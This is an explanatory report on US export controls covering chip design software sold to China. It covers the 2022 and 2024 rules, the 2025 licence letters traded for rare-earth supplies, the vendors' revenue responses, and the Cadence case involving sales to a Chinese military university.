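# Should US export controls cover chip design software sold to China?

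## What does chip design software do, and which sales to China need a US licence?

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design, simulate and check a chip before a factory makes it. A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, and practically all the chips in phones, cars and data centres are designed with EDA software. Three firms supply most of it: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor Graphics), which is based in the United States and owned by the German group Siemens. Chinese chip designers rely on all three, and this dependence has made the software a subject of export policy. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the tools for the newest type of transistor. In May 2025 it extended the requirement to nearly all chip design software, and in July it withdrew the extension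 as part of a trade deal.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls on chip design software, which its regulations call electronic computer-aided design (ECAD) software. How much a wider control could add depends on what the tools do and what the current rules already cover.

### From a description of logic to a layout file

To design a chip that multiplies numbers for a neural network, engineers first describe what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock, using a language such as Verilog. For example, the circuit might take two numbers from registers, multiply them, add the product to a running total, and store the new total. This description is called the register transfer level, or RTL. It doesn't specify transistors or geometry, and in principle the same RTL could go to any factory. Engineers run it in a simulator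 with test inputs to find errors in the logic. Design teams spend a large share of their time on this because an error found after manufacture takes months to fix and requires a new set of masks, the stencils through which the factory prints each layer.

Synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, which lists small standard circuits called cells, such as gates that compute AND or flip-flops that store one bit, and the connections among them. The tool picks the cells from a library that is specific to one factory's process and gives the area, delay and power of each. Placement then assigns every cell a position on the chip. Clock tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock signal to all the flip-flops at nearly the same moment, and routing draws the metal wires.

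These steps interact, usually because of timing. At 2 gigahertz, the clock ticks every 500 picoseconds. Suppose a flip-flop takes 40 picoseconds to output its bit, the bit takes 430 to pass through the gates and wires, and the receiving flip-flop needs it to hold steady for 50 before the next tick. The total is 520 picoseconds, 20 too many, so the chip would give wrong answers at that speed. The tool can swap in a faster cell, which draws more power, or move two cells closer together, which pushes other cells aside and may cause timing failures on other paths. On a large chip the software works through millions of such paths, and after a failure late in routing the designer may have to return to placement or even to the RTL.

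The last stage is checking the design. One program compares the finished layout with the netlist, another tests every shape against the factory's rules on widths and spacings, and others recompute timing and power using the resistance of the wires as drawn. The designers then send the factory a file in the GDSII format, which it uses to make its masks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), the first rule to single out design software for the newest transistors, treats a design tool as complete if it covers the steps from RTL to GDSII.

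Everything after the RTL depends on the process design kit, or PDK. US federal regulations define it as a software tool from the chip manufacturer that ensures a design respects the rules and limits of a particular process. Each process has its own kit, so a firm that has finished a 7-nanometre layout for TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), cannot send the same file to SMIC in China. It has to repeat most of the physical design with SMIC's kit.

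An EDA vendor keeps delivering updates, support and licence keys for years after signing a contract, and export rules can apply to each delivery. When a foundry revises its PDK as it tunes a new process, the vendor has to update its tools to match. Customers also need help from the vendor's engineers when they run into faults. Most customers rent the tools for a fixed term. The tools check for a valid licence key each time they start, and they stop working when the key expires.

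### Why three firms supply most of the flow

A complete flow consists of dozens of programs whose calculations have to agree. If the placement tool estimates delays differently from the final timing check, the designer learns of failing paths only at the end. A firm that owns every program in the flow can build them around shared timing and power calculations. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA assembled their product ranges over about four decades, in large part by buying smaller companies with one strong product. Their coverage is still uneven. Synopsys and Cadence both sell a full digital flow, while Siemens EDA is strongest in checking the finished layout.

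Foundries reinforce the concentration by certifying particular tools for each new process and working with the software firms long before the process opens to customers. A newcomer needs early PDKs to make its tool accurate, but a foundry has little reason to share them with a firm that has no customers at the leading edge. Chip designers are also cautious about switching tools. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars, so a cheaper tool that misses one error saves nothing, and design teams have years of scripts and training built around the tools they know. Rivals can do well in a single step, such as circuit simulation or analogue layout, but very few can handle the whole design of a large digital chip, which is why a US licence requirement has so much effect.

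### Tools for gate-all-around transistors: the 2022 rule

US rules sort controlled goods, software and know-how by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Each entry gives the reasons for control, and a country chart shows which destinations require a licence for those reasons.

The entry for the newest design tools originated in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. Its members agreed on a batch of new controls in December 2021, and the US adopted four of them in a rule the following August, according to *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The four covered gallium oxide and diamond, which are materials for high-power electronics; a combustion method for gas turbines; and design software for gate-all-around transistors. BIS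 acted early on these technologies because it judged that they met Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security.

A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. The FinFET, the type used in most advanced chips of the past decade, has a gate that covers three sides of the channel. The gate-all-around transistor, or GAAFET, has a gate that surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage and lets the device shrink further. BIS said this design was key to processes of 3 nanometres and below. It also cited military uses, including radiation-hardened chips for communication satellites.

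The resulting entry, ECCN 3D006, covers ECAD software "specially designed" for developing integrated circuits with any GAAFET structure. The software must also be specially designed either to take a design from RTL to GDSII (or an equivalent format) or to optimise power or timing rules. On a plain reading, the entry does not cover a simulator that only tests RTL, because the design has no transistor type at that stage. It does cover a synthesis or routing tool built for GAAFET cells. The entry applies whether or not the software is supplied with a PDK. PDKs themselves are controlled less strictly, because under a note in the eCFR the main entries for chip technology do not apply to a PDK unless it includes libraries for certain circuits that the rules control separately.

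The scope of ECCN 3D006 depends heavily on the term "specially designed", which in general US export law refers to properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled function. This test is hard to apply to design tools because a modern routing program handles FinFET and GAAFET layouts with largely the same code and takes the differences from the PDK. BIS wrote in the 2022 rule that ECAD tools differ by capability rather than by the kind of chip, and that, with proprietary information involved, the test "can be difficult to ascertain in specific ECAD software". It therefore asked industry which features are particularly suited to GAAFET design, suggesting candidates such as routing, clock trees and thermal analysis, and took comments until 14 September 2022. The other three controls took effect immediately, on 15 August, while ECCN 3D006 took effect on 14 October.

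For national security reasons, the US requires a licence to export software under 3D006 to a long list of countries, including China. A licence exception can cover sales to close allies. In August 2026, the entry in the code still had its 2022 wording.

### Packaging, older lithography and licence keys: the December 2024 rule

A Chinese firm could comply fully with 3D006 and still design a powerful AI chip with FinFETs. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed part of that gap with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule deals mainly with chipmaking equipment and memory, but four of its provisions concern design software.

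ECCN 3D992.b covers software for integrating several dies, or pieces of silicon, into one multi-chip circuit. It applies only if the software does floor planning and allows the co-design or co-simulation of die and package. AI processors commonly share a package with stacks of fast memory, so their designers need such software. BIS's explanation described complex three-dimensional floorplans and advanced simulation of signal degradation, but the entry sets a lower bar, because it doesn't require the floor planning to be complex or three-dimensional, or the simulation to be advanced. The entry creates a licence requirement for every buyer in China, whatever type of transistor the chip uses.

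ECCN 3D993.b covers a wider range of software but applies to far fewer buyers. It covers ECAD software "designed or modified" for chips made with multipatterning, in which a factory prints one layer in several exposures to get finer lines than its machines could print in one. Chinese foundries need the technique at 7 nanometres because they cannot buy the newest lithography machines. ECCN 3D993.c covers software that corrects mask patterns for distortion in printing. A licence is required only when the buyer has a "Footnote 5" mark on the Entity List, which BIS gives to organisations that it connects with China's production of advanced chips. BIS explained that the equipment in the parallel entry also has legitimate uses in older processes and did not justify a nationwide requirement.

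The broadest provision is an end-use rule with no ECCN, section 744.23 of the regulations. Its current text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Any ECAD software under US jurisdiction needs a licence when the seller knows that the customer will use it to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in China. The same applies to technology computer-aided design (TCAD) software, which simulates the manufacturing process and transistor physics. BIS presented this in 2024 as a clarification of an existing restriction.

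"Advanced-node" covers far more than GAAFETs. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), a logic chip qualifies if it uses non-planar transistors or is made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or less. A 7-nanometre FinFET chip meets both criteria. Memory chips have their own thresholds. A DRAM chip, for example, qualifies if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres.

No licence exception overrides this design rule, and BIS reviews applications for China with a presumption of denial. However, it presumes approval for buyers that are headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries and have no Chinese majority owner. It decides case by case when a foreign-made product that is not subject to the licence requirement does the same job. This case-by-case review becomes more important for design software as Chinese tools improve.

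The fourth provision, section 734.19(b), covers licence keys. Under this provision, which BIS added in its December 2024 rule, a key has the same classification as the software it opens, including when the key renews an existing subscription. If the software needs a licence, so does the key, even if the customer has used the program lawfully for years. For example, if BIS imposes a new requirement halfway through a three-year contract, the customer keeps its installed copy, but the vendor may not send the next key without permission. If BIS has licensed the software, that licence also covers its keys until the licence expires, but not upgrades. The provision does not cover keys that unlock dormant features in a working product, which remain subject to older policies.

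### Listed buyers, military buyers and everyone else

Some customers need a licence almost regardless of how the tool is classified. The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, including Huawei and SMIC. Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Entries commonly require a licence for everything under US jurisdiction, and BIS usually refuses applications. When it does, the buyer cannot obtain even a tool for twenty-year-old chipmaking processes, or a software key for a tool it already has.

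In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Two months later, it suspended this change until 9 November 2026 and said it could prolong the suspension (BIS, 2025). After that date, a vendor can treat an unlisted subsidiary of a listed firm as an ordinary customer only if the suspension is still in force.

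Military customers face separate limits. The main one, section 744.21 of the regulations, requires a licence for many otherwise uncontrolled electronics and software when the seller knows of a military end use or end user in China. A second limit, described in a note to the ordinary software entry in the eCFR, covers software for developing microprocessors that perform at least 5 billion floating-point operations a second and handle 32 bits or more at a time. Almost any current processor meets that threshold.

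Most EDA software falls under the remaining class, ECCN 3D991, which covers software to develop or produce general-purpose electronics. BIS controls this class only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not trigger a licence requirement for China. An ordinary Chinese customer can therefore normally buy the software, renew it and get support without a US licence. The letters of May 2025 stopped these licence-free sales for some weeks.

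### One tool, five sales

In this example, an American firm sells two versions of a placement and routing tool. The base version is classified under 3D991. The second has functions built for GAAFET cells, which bring it under 3D006. The buyer is a chip designer in Shanghai with no military business. It is on the Entity List only in the last row.

| Sale | Deciding rule | Licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Base version, for a 28 nm planar chip from a Chinese factory with no advanced production | ECCN 3D991 | No |
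| Base version, for a 7 nm FinFET chip from a factory in Taiwan | ECCN 3D991; the end-use rule concerns production in China | No, for the software |
| Base version, for a 7 nm FinFET chip from a factory in China | Section 744.23 | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| GAAFET version, for any design | ECCN 3D006 | Yes |
| Either version, to a buyer on the Entity List | The buyer's entry on the list | Yes, and BIS usually refuses |

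The two 7-nanometre sales involve the same program and perhaps the same RTL, and differ only in where the factory is. The rule depends on what the seller knows, which in US export law includes what it has reason to know. A customer who asks the vendor for help with SMIC's PDK for a 7-nanometre process reveals both the node and the country. But if the customer loads the kit on its own machines without asking for help, the vendor may have little evidence of either.

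The GAAFET control applies to the tool, whatever chip it is used to design. The Shanghai designer would need a licence for the second version even to lay out a 28-nanometre chip, so vendors have a reason to keep GAAFET functions in separate products. Someone who managed to design a GAAFET chip with the base version would fall outside 3D006, but section 744.23 would still apply if a Chinese factory were to make the chip.

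The Taiwan row needs the most care as of December 2026. Rules on foundries already restrict what the factory may make and ship for Chinese designers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that tightens those restrictions and addresses the design of advanced-node chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), concerns remote use of computing chips and does not mention design software. A vendor with a customer in this position would still have to read the new design provisions before shipping.

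## Why did Washington block design software in May 2025 and allow it again in July?

The episode began on 4 April 2025, when China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements, metals used in electric motors, medical scanners and weapons. China does about 90 per cent of the world's rare earth processing, as KVIA reported, and American manufacturers had few other suppliers. According to NTD's *US Lifts China Export Curbs on Chip Design Software, Ethane*, Chinese shipments of rare-earth magnets to the United States fell from 967 tons in January to 272 in April and 51 in May.

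On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, the two governments announced a 90-day tariff truce. US officials understood it to include a Chinese promise to release the minerals. China was still slow to issue the licences, which the US saw as a violation of the spirit of the agreement, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). On 23 May, BIS began sending letters to makers of chip design software.

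### What the letters stopped

An "is-informed" letter imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it, without a published rule. BIS sent one to Cadence on 23 May and one to Synopsys on 29 May. Siemens EDA received a similar notice, and The Edge Singapore reported that the curbs also applied to smaller toolmakers. Synopsys (2025) suspended its full-year financial forecast on the day its letter arrived.

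According to a Cadence regulatory filing quoted by TipRanks, the company needed a licence for software under ECCN 3D991, which ordinary Chinese customers had been able to buy freely, and for related know-how under ECCN 3E991. The requirement applied whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere in the world. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk of use in or diversion to" a military end use. Because being in China was enough to trigger the requirement, on its face it also covered the Shanghai design office of an American or European chip company.

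*BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, called the letters a new use of an old tool because they named China itself as a risk, while earlier letters had usually named particular organisations. According to the firm, copies already installed in China kept running, but the vendors could no longer send updates or patches or provide other services. A design team in the middle of a project would therefore keep its tools but lose technical support. New licence keys also needed permission, so more customers would have lost their tools as their subscriptions ran out.

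### The same finding for ethane

On 23 May BIS also wrote to Enterprise Products Partners, a Texas pipeline company, about ethane, a component of natural gas used mostly to make plastics. The company disclosed that BIS had found an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China, the same phrase as in the Cadence letter. BIS was specifically concerned about China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian industry and the armed forces share technology. The company also reported that BIS gave notice in June that it intended to refuse licences for three ethane cargoes totalling about 2.2 million barrels.

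Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimated in CSIS's *U.S.-China Trade Talks in London* (2025) that China would lose no more than 5 or 6 per cent of its capacity to make ethylene, the main building block of plastics, in the short term. Ethane made up only 8 to 10 per cent of the feedstock for China's ethylene, and many Chinese plants could switch to naphtha, an oil product. American producers had no other market for the ethane they had sold to China, and were losing roughly $2 million a day in exports while loaded tankers sat off Houston.

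Design software gave Washington leverage because Chinese chip designers had no ready substitute, although blocking it did little damage in the first week, since the installed tools still worked. Trivium China, a research consultancy, judged that a lasting ban would have been disproportionately disruptive. In the same weeks, BIS restricted some jet engine technology and nuclear materials, and the administration began revoking the visas of Chinese students.

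### From the phone call to the withdrawal

President Trump and President Xi spoke by phone on 5 June. Two days later China's Commerce Ministry said it had approved some rare-earth applications, and on 9 June negotiators met in London. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described the plan on television that day. Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) reports that he expected Washington to ease its export controls "immediately after the handshake" and China to release rare earths "in volume".

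Lawless and Moritsugu (2025) reported in *U.S. and China agree on framework to resolve trade dispute* that the two sides had a framework after two days of talks. The software letters nevertheless stayed in force. American officials said the parties signed the deal on 24 June, but the full text had still not been released when CSIS's *London Calling* reviewed the deal. On 27 June, China's Commerce Ministry said that China would review and approve export applications that met its legal conditions, and that the United States would cancel "a series of restrictive measures" (S&P Global, 2025).

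BIS withdrew the software letters on 2 July, 40 days after the first one. It withdrew the ethane requirement the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Rules for Ethane Exports to China, Producers Say* (2025). Synopsys (2025) and Cadence said they were restoring access for Chinese customers. Siemens had restored full access to products under 3D991 and 3E991 by 3 July, according to a spokesperson cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). The older controls on tools for gate-all-around transistors, on advanced-node design for Chinese factories and on listed buyers stayed in place.

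### A security control or a bargaining move?

The risk that BIS cited was real. Later in July it fined Cadence $95 million for illegal exports to organisations on the Entity List. Between 2015 and 2020 Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had sold or lent design tools and related items on 56 occasions to an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes. BIS found that some of the items belonged to 3D991 and 3E991, the classes in the May letters. But the university was already on the Entity List, so existing rules forbade those sales even without a nationwide requirement.

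If military risk had driven the decision in May, BIS would probably have consulted the other agencies that normally take part. It would have granted or refused licences according to the buyer, and kept the licence requirement until the risk fell or another safeguard was in place. A bargaining move would instead begin when it was useful in the trade dispute, cover unrelated goods, and end when China made concessions.

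The known facts mostly fit the view that Washington used the controls for bargaining. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reports that the Commerce Department imposed some of that period's curbs without telling officials at agencies that are usually involved. Nobody has pointed to a change in China's military use of design software between 23 May and 2 July, but the handling of mineral licences did change. When BIS withdrew the letters, it dropped the requirement for every ordinary customer, including designers of AI processors. Three weeks earlier, Hassett had said what Washington wanted in return. Before the London talks had settled anything, Kirkland & Ellis expected that BIS might retract the letters if relations improved.

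The matching wording in the software and ethane letters is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a legal formula. Enterprise Products Partners identified the legal basis of its letter as section 744.21(b) of the export regulations, part of the rule on military end uses. That provision lets BIS act by letter only on a finding of this kind. The ethane letter does show how easily the formula could be met, since BIS applied it to a raw material for plastics.

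On the available evidence, the administration most likely imposed the licence requirement so that it could trade it away in negotiations. A BIS study of software diversion from before April 2025, or licence decisions in June that separated safe buyers from risky ones, would suggest instead that some officials wanted the control for its own sake.

### What the negotiators bought

US officials spoke openly about the exchange. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 11 June that if China wanted to annoy the United States, the country was "strong enough to annoy you back equally". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the result "a de-escalation", Fortune (2025) reported. China badly wanted to discuss controls. Tobin (2025) reports in *How US has tried to control China's tech* that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, recalled the Chinese side raising them at every meeting in eight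 years of negotiating.

The United States also seemed to give up little. It withdrew only measures from the previous month or so, and in the London talks it did not offer to relax its ban on the most advanced Nvidia chips. On this argument, negotiators imposed a restriction in May and lifted it in July in exchange for magnets for factories that might otherwise have stopped. If a government refuses on principle to bargain with its strongest exports, the other side can still do so.

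It is less clear how much of the magnet supply the deal restored. In early July Bessent said that magnets were flowing but "not flowing as they did before April 4" (quoted in Asia Times). The terms were also uneven, because BIS dropped its licence requirement for ordinary software sales, while China kept its licensing system and promised to approve applications that met its conditions. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote in a letter of 22 July that Chinese licences expire, so supply could stop again, and that applicants had to hand over client lists and product diagrams (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

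It is also impossible to say what the restrictions on design software achieved by themselves, because negotiators traded them together with those on ethane, jet engines and visas, under the threat of further tariffs. The ethane curb hurt American firms more than Chinese ones, so the software and jet engine restrictions probably accounted for most of the effect, but no public evidence shows how much each contributed.

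### The case against trading controls away

Krishnamoorthi objected to the exchange. He wrote that the United States could not secure minerals by "trading against other national security priorities", and he asked BIS to explain how freeing design software served security. BIS had withdrawn only the letters and left the tools' entries on the control list unchanged, although he described the tools as coming off the list. Five days later he and Gregory Meeks, another senior House Democrat, told Lutnick that bargaining with chip controls "risks eroding the credibility of our export controls regime", according to The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors*.

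The legal argument in the letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) is less decisive than its argument about credibility. The letter quotes the statutory purposes of export controls, which include furthering US foreign policy as well as limiting other countries' military potential. Regaining mineral supplies might qualify as foreign policy. But BIS had given a military reason for the block, and companies and allied governments that saw it drop that reason within six weeks had grounds to doubt the next one it gave.

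A control on design software works best when other countries adopt it, as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did with gate-all-around tools. Other countries did not adopt the controls in the May letters. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which concerns AI chips, argues that partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable American position to follow and that frequent reversals upset their industrial planning. Luck made a similar point about buyers of American energy. Neither shows an ally refusing to join a control because of the 2025 deal, so damage to American credibility is plausible but has not been measured.

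There is better evidence that one concession leads to the next. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a former National Security Council official, had no strong view on whether the May curbs mattered to security, but he worried that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China would keep pushing. On 9 June Hassett ruled out easing controls on "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", and he counted the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China, as part of that. In mid-July the administration let Nvidia sell the H20, and Lutnick linked the decision to the magnets deal. The research firm Rhodium Group read the reversal partly as an implicit admission that China's pressure worked.

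Republicans complained too. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, called export controls "a frontline defense" when he questioned the government's plan to take a share of H20 revenue (Axios, 2025). Fear of retaliation also appeared to be holding back new measures. BIS had been under instructions for months to avoid tough moves on China, according to OODA Loop's summary of a press report that drew on eight current and former officials and others.

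Trump had traded away an export control before. In 2018 he lifted a ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, at Xi's personal request. The 2025 curbs were new in that officials openly presented them as part of a trade strategy.

### The October threat and the rule on subsidiaries

The truce broke down in the autumn. On 29 September 2025 BIS began extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, and on 9 October China announced wider controls on minerals and related technology. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods (Fortune, 2025), along with export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November (The Japan Times, 2025). He did not define critical software, but the phrase could easily have covered every design tool that BIS had allowed back on sale to China in July.

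The threat never took effect. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. According to *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, by the law firm Wiley, BIS suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year from 10 November in return for China delaying its October controls.

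That concession supports the critics more than the software deal does, because the United States put on hold a measure it had prepared for security reasons. The subsidiaries rule was a published regulation aimed at a familiar way around the Entity List. Officials had drafted it before the London talks and were already debating how to time it to avoid disturbing the negotiations. The May letters were improvised, and Washington lost little by withdrawing them.

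The rule is still on hold in December 2026. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. China also extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Until 10 January, vendors can sell ordinary design tools to an unlisted Huawei subsidiary without a licence, provided no other restriction applies. If the suspension lapses, they will need a licence even to renew the subsidiary's software keys.

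The reported results of the 2026 Trump–Xi meetings, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, do not include design software. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the first two: bodies for trade and investment, a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, better communication on AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January. The leaders may have discussed the software in private. Either way, a new curb on it would strain what Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, calls an unwritten bargain, in which Washington holds off on new technology controls and China keeps supplying the minerals.

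Washington tested that bargain days before the Shenzhen meeting, when BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign ministry said the move "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides", but the leaders still met, so the truce has not ruled out every new control. Meanwhile, US officials were complaining again that magnets arrived too slowly. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before the truce and the suspension of the subsidiaries rule expire.

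## How have Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA responded, and can the rules be enforced?

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA have mostly responded to new controls by halting the affected sales and continuing the rest of their Chinese business. The first control on tools for gate-all-around transistors, in October 2022, did not visibly hurt Cadence, whose Chinese revenue rose from about $522 million in 2022 to $680 million in 2023, the control's first full year, according to the quarterly figures in OpenCapital's *China — Revenue*. Some customers may have bought early because they feared further rules, and revenue fell to $573 million in 2024. In its filing for the quarter to June 2026, Cadence (2026) said it expected the current controls to have only a limited effect on its business.

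### What the 2025 block cost the firms

The letters of May 2025 were a much bigger threat because they covered ordinary tools and customers. Synopsys cut off its Chinese customers, but restored part of the service while the block was still in force. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, reported that Synopsys resumed sales of some hardware and of design IP, the ready-made circuit blocks customers build into their chips. Synopsys also reopened its support site but limited access to documents about the software. Sales of its main design tools remained suspended, and it could not take on new customers.

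Cadence's Chinese revenue dipped during the block and then jumped. The table combines OpenCapital's figures with those in Cadence's filing.

| Quarter | Cadence revenue from China | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $139 million | 11% |
| April–June 2025 (block begins) | $121 million | 9% |
| July–September 2025 (block lifted on 2 July) | $245 million | 18% |
| October–December 2025 | $175 million | 12% |
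| January–March 2026 | $189 million | 13% |
| April–June 2026 | $236 million | 15% |

The bank Mizuho estimated that the block cost Cadence about $56 million, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. In the quarter after the block, Cadence's revenue from China was about $60 million above the average of the next two quarters, so it probably made most of the delayed sales within weeks. Cadence told investors who had worried about a long drop in spending by Chinese customers that customer behaviour in China was "back to normal", according to MarketBeat.

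Synopsys had a harder time, reporting in September 2025 that quarterly revenue from design IP had fallen to $427.6 million from $463.1 million a year earlier. Its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said that expected deals had fallen through because of the restrictions on China, but he also mentioned trouble at a large foundry customer (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The published figures don't show how much each contributed to the decline. Chinese customers may find it easier to delay buying IP for their next chip than to stop paying for the tools they are using on the current one.

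Synopsys was also exposed to retaliation because it needed approval from China's competition regulator to buy the simulation software maker Ansys for $35 billion. Wang reports in *China delays Synopsys–Ansys deal amid heightened US tech export curbs* that the regulator delayed its decision after the May letters. Synopsys completed the purchase in mid-July, two weeks after BIS withdrew the letters.

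Synopsys received about $990 million, or 16 per cent of its revenue, from China in the 2024 financial year. Siemens EDA's dependence on China is harder to measure because it is a small part of a large industrial group. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, could only estimate its worldwide revenue, at $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2025. Siemens is still courting Chinese customers. Chen (2026) reported in *Semicon China 2026* that a Siemens executive gave an opening keynote on AI-driven design tools at the 2026 SEMICON China trade fair.

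### Synopsys's search for a Chinese AI partner

On 30 September 2026, Synopsys announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to build GPT-Synopsys, an AI model for chip design (Synopsys, 2026). The model will operate the design tools itself, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026). An AI agent could make many rounds of routing and timing fixes without waiting for an engineer.

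OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so Synopsys needs another partner there. Ravi Subramanian, its chief product management officer, told Nikkei Asia that the company had begun exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to make similar tools for the Chinese market. IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026) summarises the interview. Subramanian said chip firms now had to complete a design in under a year and were running more projects at once.

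Under the current rules, Synopsys could probably share ordinary tools and manuals without a licence with a Chinese lab that is not on the Entity List, as long as the work didn't involve gate-all-around functions or advanced chips to be made in Chinese factories. Some labs are effectively off limits, including Zhipu, which BIS added to the list in January 2025. Even a lawful partnership might help Chinese toolmakers, because a lab that trained a model to run Synopsys's tools would learn a lot about automating any design flow.

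### Do Chinese sales pay for American research?

The industry's main argument against wider controls is that Chinese customers help fund the research that keeps American tools ahead. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a German analyst of chip policy, wrote in a 2022 paper that the firms got about 15 per cent of their revenue from China and spent about 35 per cent of revenue on research.

A firm with $100 of revenue, $15 of it from China, might spend $35 on research. If it loses the Chinese revenue and still spends 35 per cent of revenue on research, its research budget falls to 0.35 × $85, or $29.75, a cut of 15 per cent. The percentage cut always equals China's share of revenue, whatever fraction the firm spends on research, because that fraction cancels out.

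The estimate is similar with newer figures. China accounted for 13 per cent of Cadence's revenue in 2025, or about $680 million, and 14 per cent in the first half of 2026. If Cadence still spends about 35 per cent of revenue on research, losing its China sales would cut its research budget by roughly $240 million a year. For Synopsys, the 2024 figure implies a cut of 16 per cent.

This assumes that managers would cut research in proportion to revenue, but they could accept lower profits instead. In the first half of 2026 Cadence made $938 million before tax, and its Chinese revenue was $426 million. If it had lost all of that revenue and saved nothing in costs, it would still have made about $513 million before tax with its research budget intact. Shareholders would object to losing 45 per cent of the profit, and managers would probably make some cuts, but they would decide how large those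 cuts were.

Growth in other countries would also make up for part of the loss. Cadence's revenue outside China was $375 million higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although some of the increase came from a business it bought in February. At that pace, it would take a little over a year to replace the Chinese revenue. Synopsys is growing faster, largely because of Ansys, and in August Synopsys (2026) raised its revenue forecast for the 2026 financial year to about $9.7 billion. If its Chinese revenue had stayed at the 2024 level, it would now be about 10 per cent of the total. However, the firms would have had this growth anyway, so losing their Chinese revenue would still leave them with smaller research budgets.

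Some of the revenue might move to other countries. Cadence attributes sales to the country where customers use the product, so its figure for China includes sales to the Chinese offices of foreign chip companies. Under a country-wide ban, some of those companies would move the work to India or Taiwan and keep paying for the tools there.

The funding argument therefore holds, but it is weaker than the 15 per cent figure suggests. Losing the entire Chinese market permanently would probably set the firms back by about a year of growth. The 2025 block was too short to test this, since Cadence's Chinese revenue was higher in 2025 than in 2024. The argument would be stronger if the lost revenue went to Chinese toolmakers and funded their research.

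### Cadence and the university in Changsha

Cadence's sales to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) show how a vendor can break the existing rules for years. China's Central Military Commission leads the university. BIS put NUDT on the Entity List on 18 February 2015 because it had used American parts in its supercomputers. Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues the same day that sales to the university would now need a licence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025).

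Cadence's records listed the customer as Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which had held an account since at least 2002. Its recorded address was 54 Beiya Road, almost identical to 54 Deya Road on the university's campus. In May 2015 Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 the sales executive in charge of the account told a professor at the university that they could keep using CSCC's name or any other entity's.

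Many people at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had reason to know who the customer was. Technicians installed hardware on the university's campus, a military site with strict security rules. Sales staff emailed licence keys to university addresses, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's website. A regional sales director gave a presentation in 2016 that listed the university as embargoed. In 2019 a manager had a weekly sales email recalled and resent without its reference to the People's Liberation Army.

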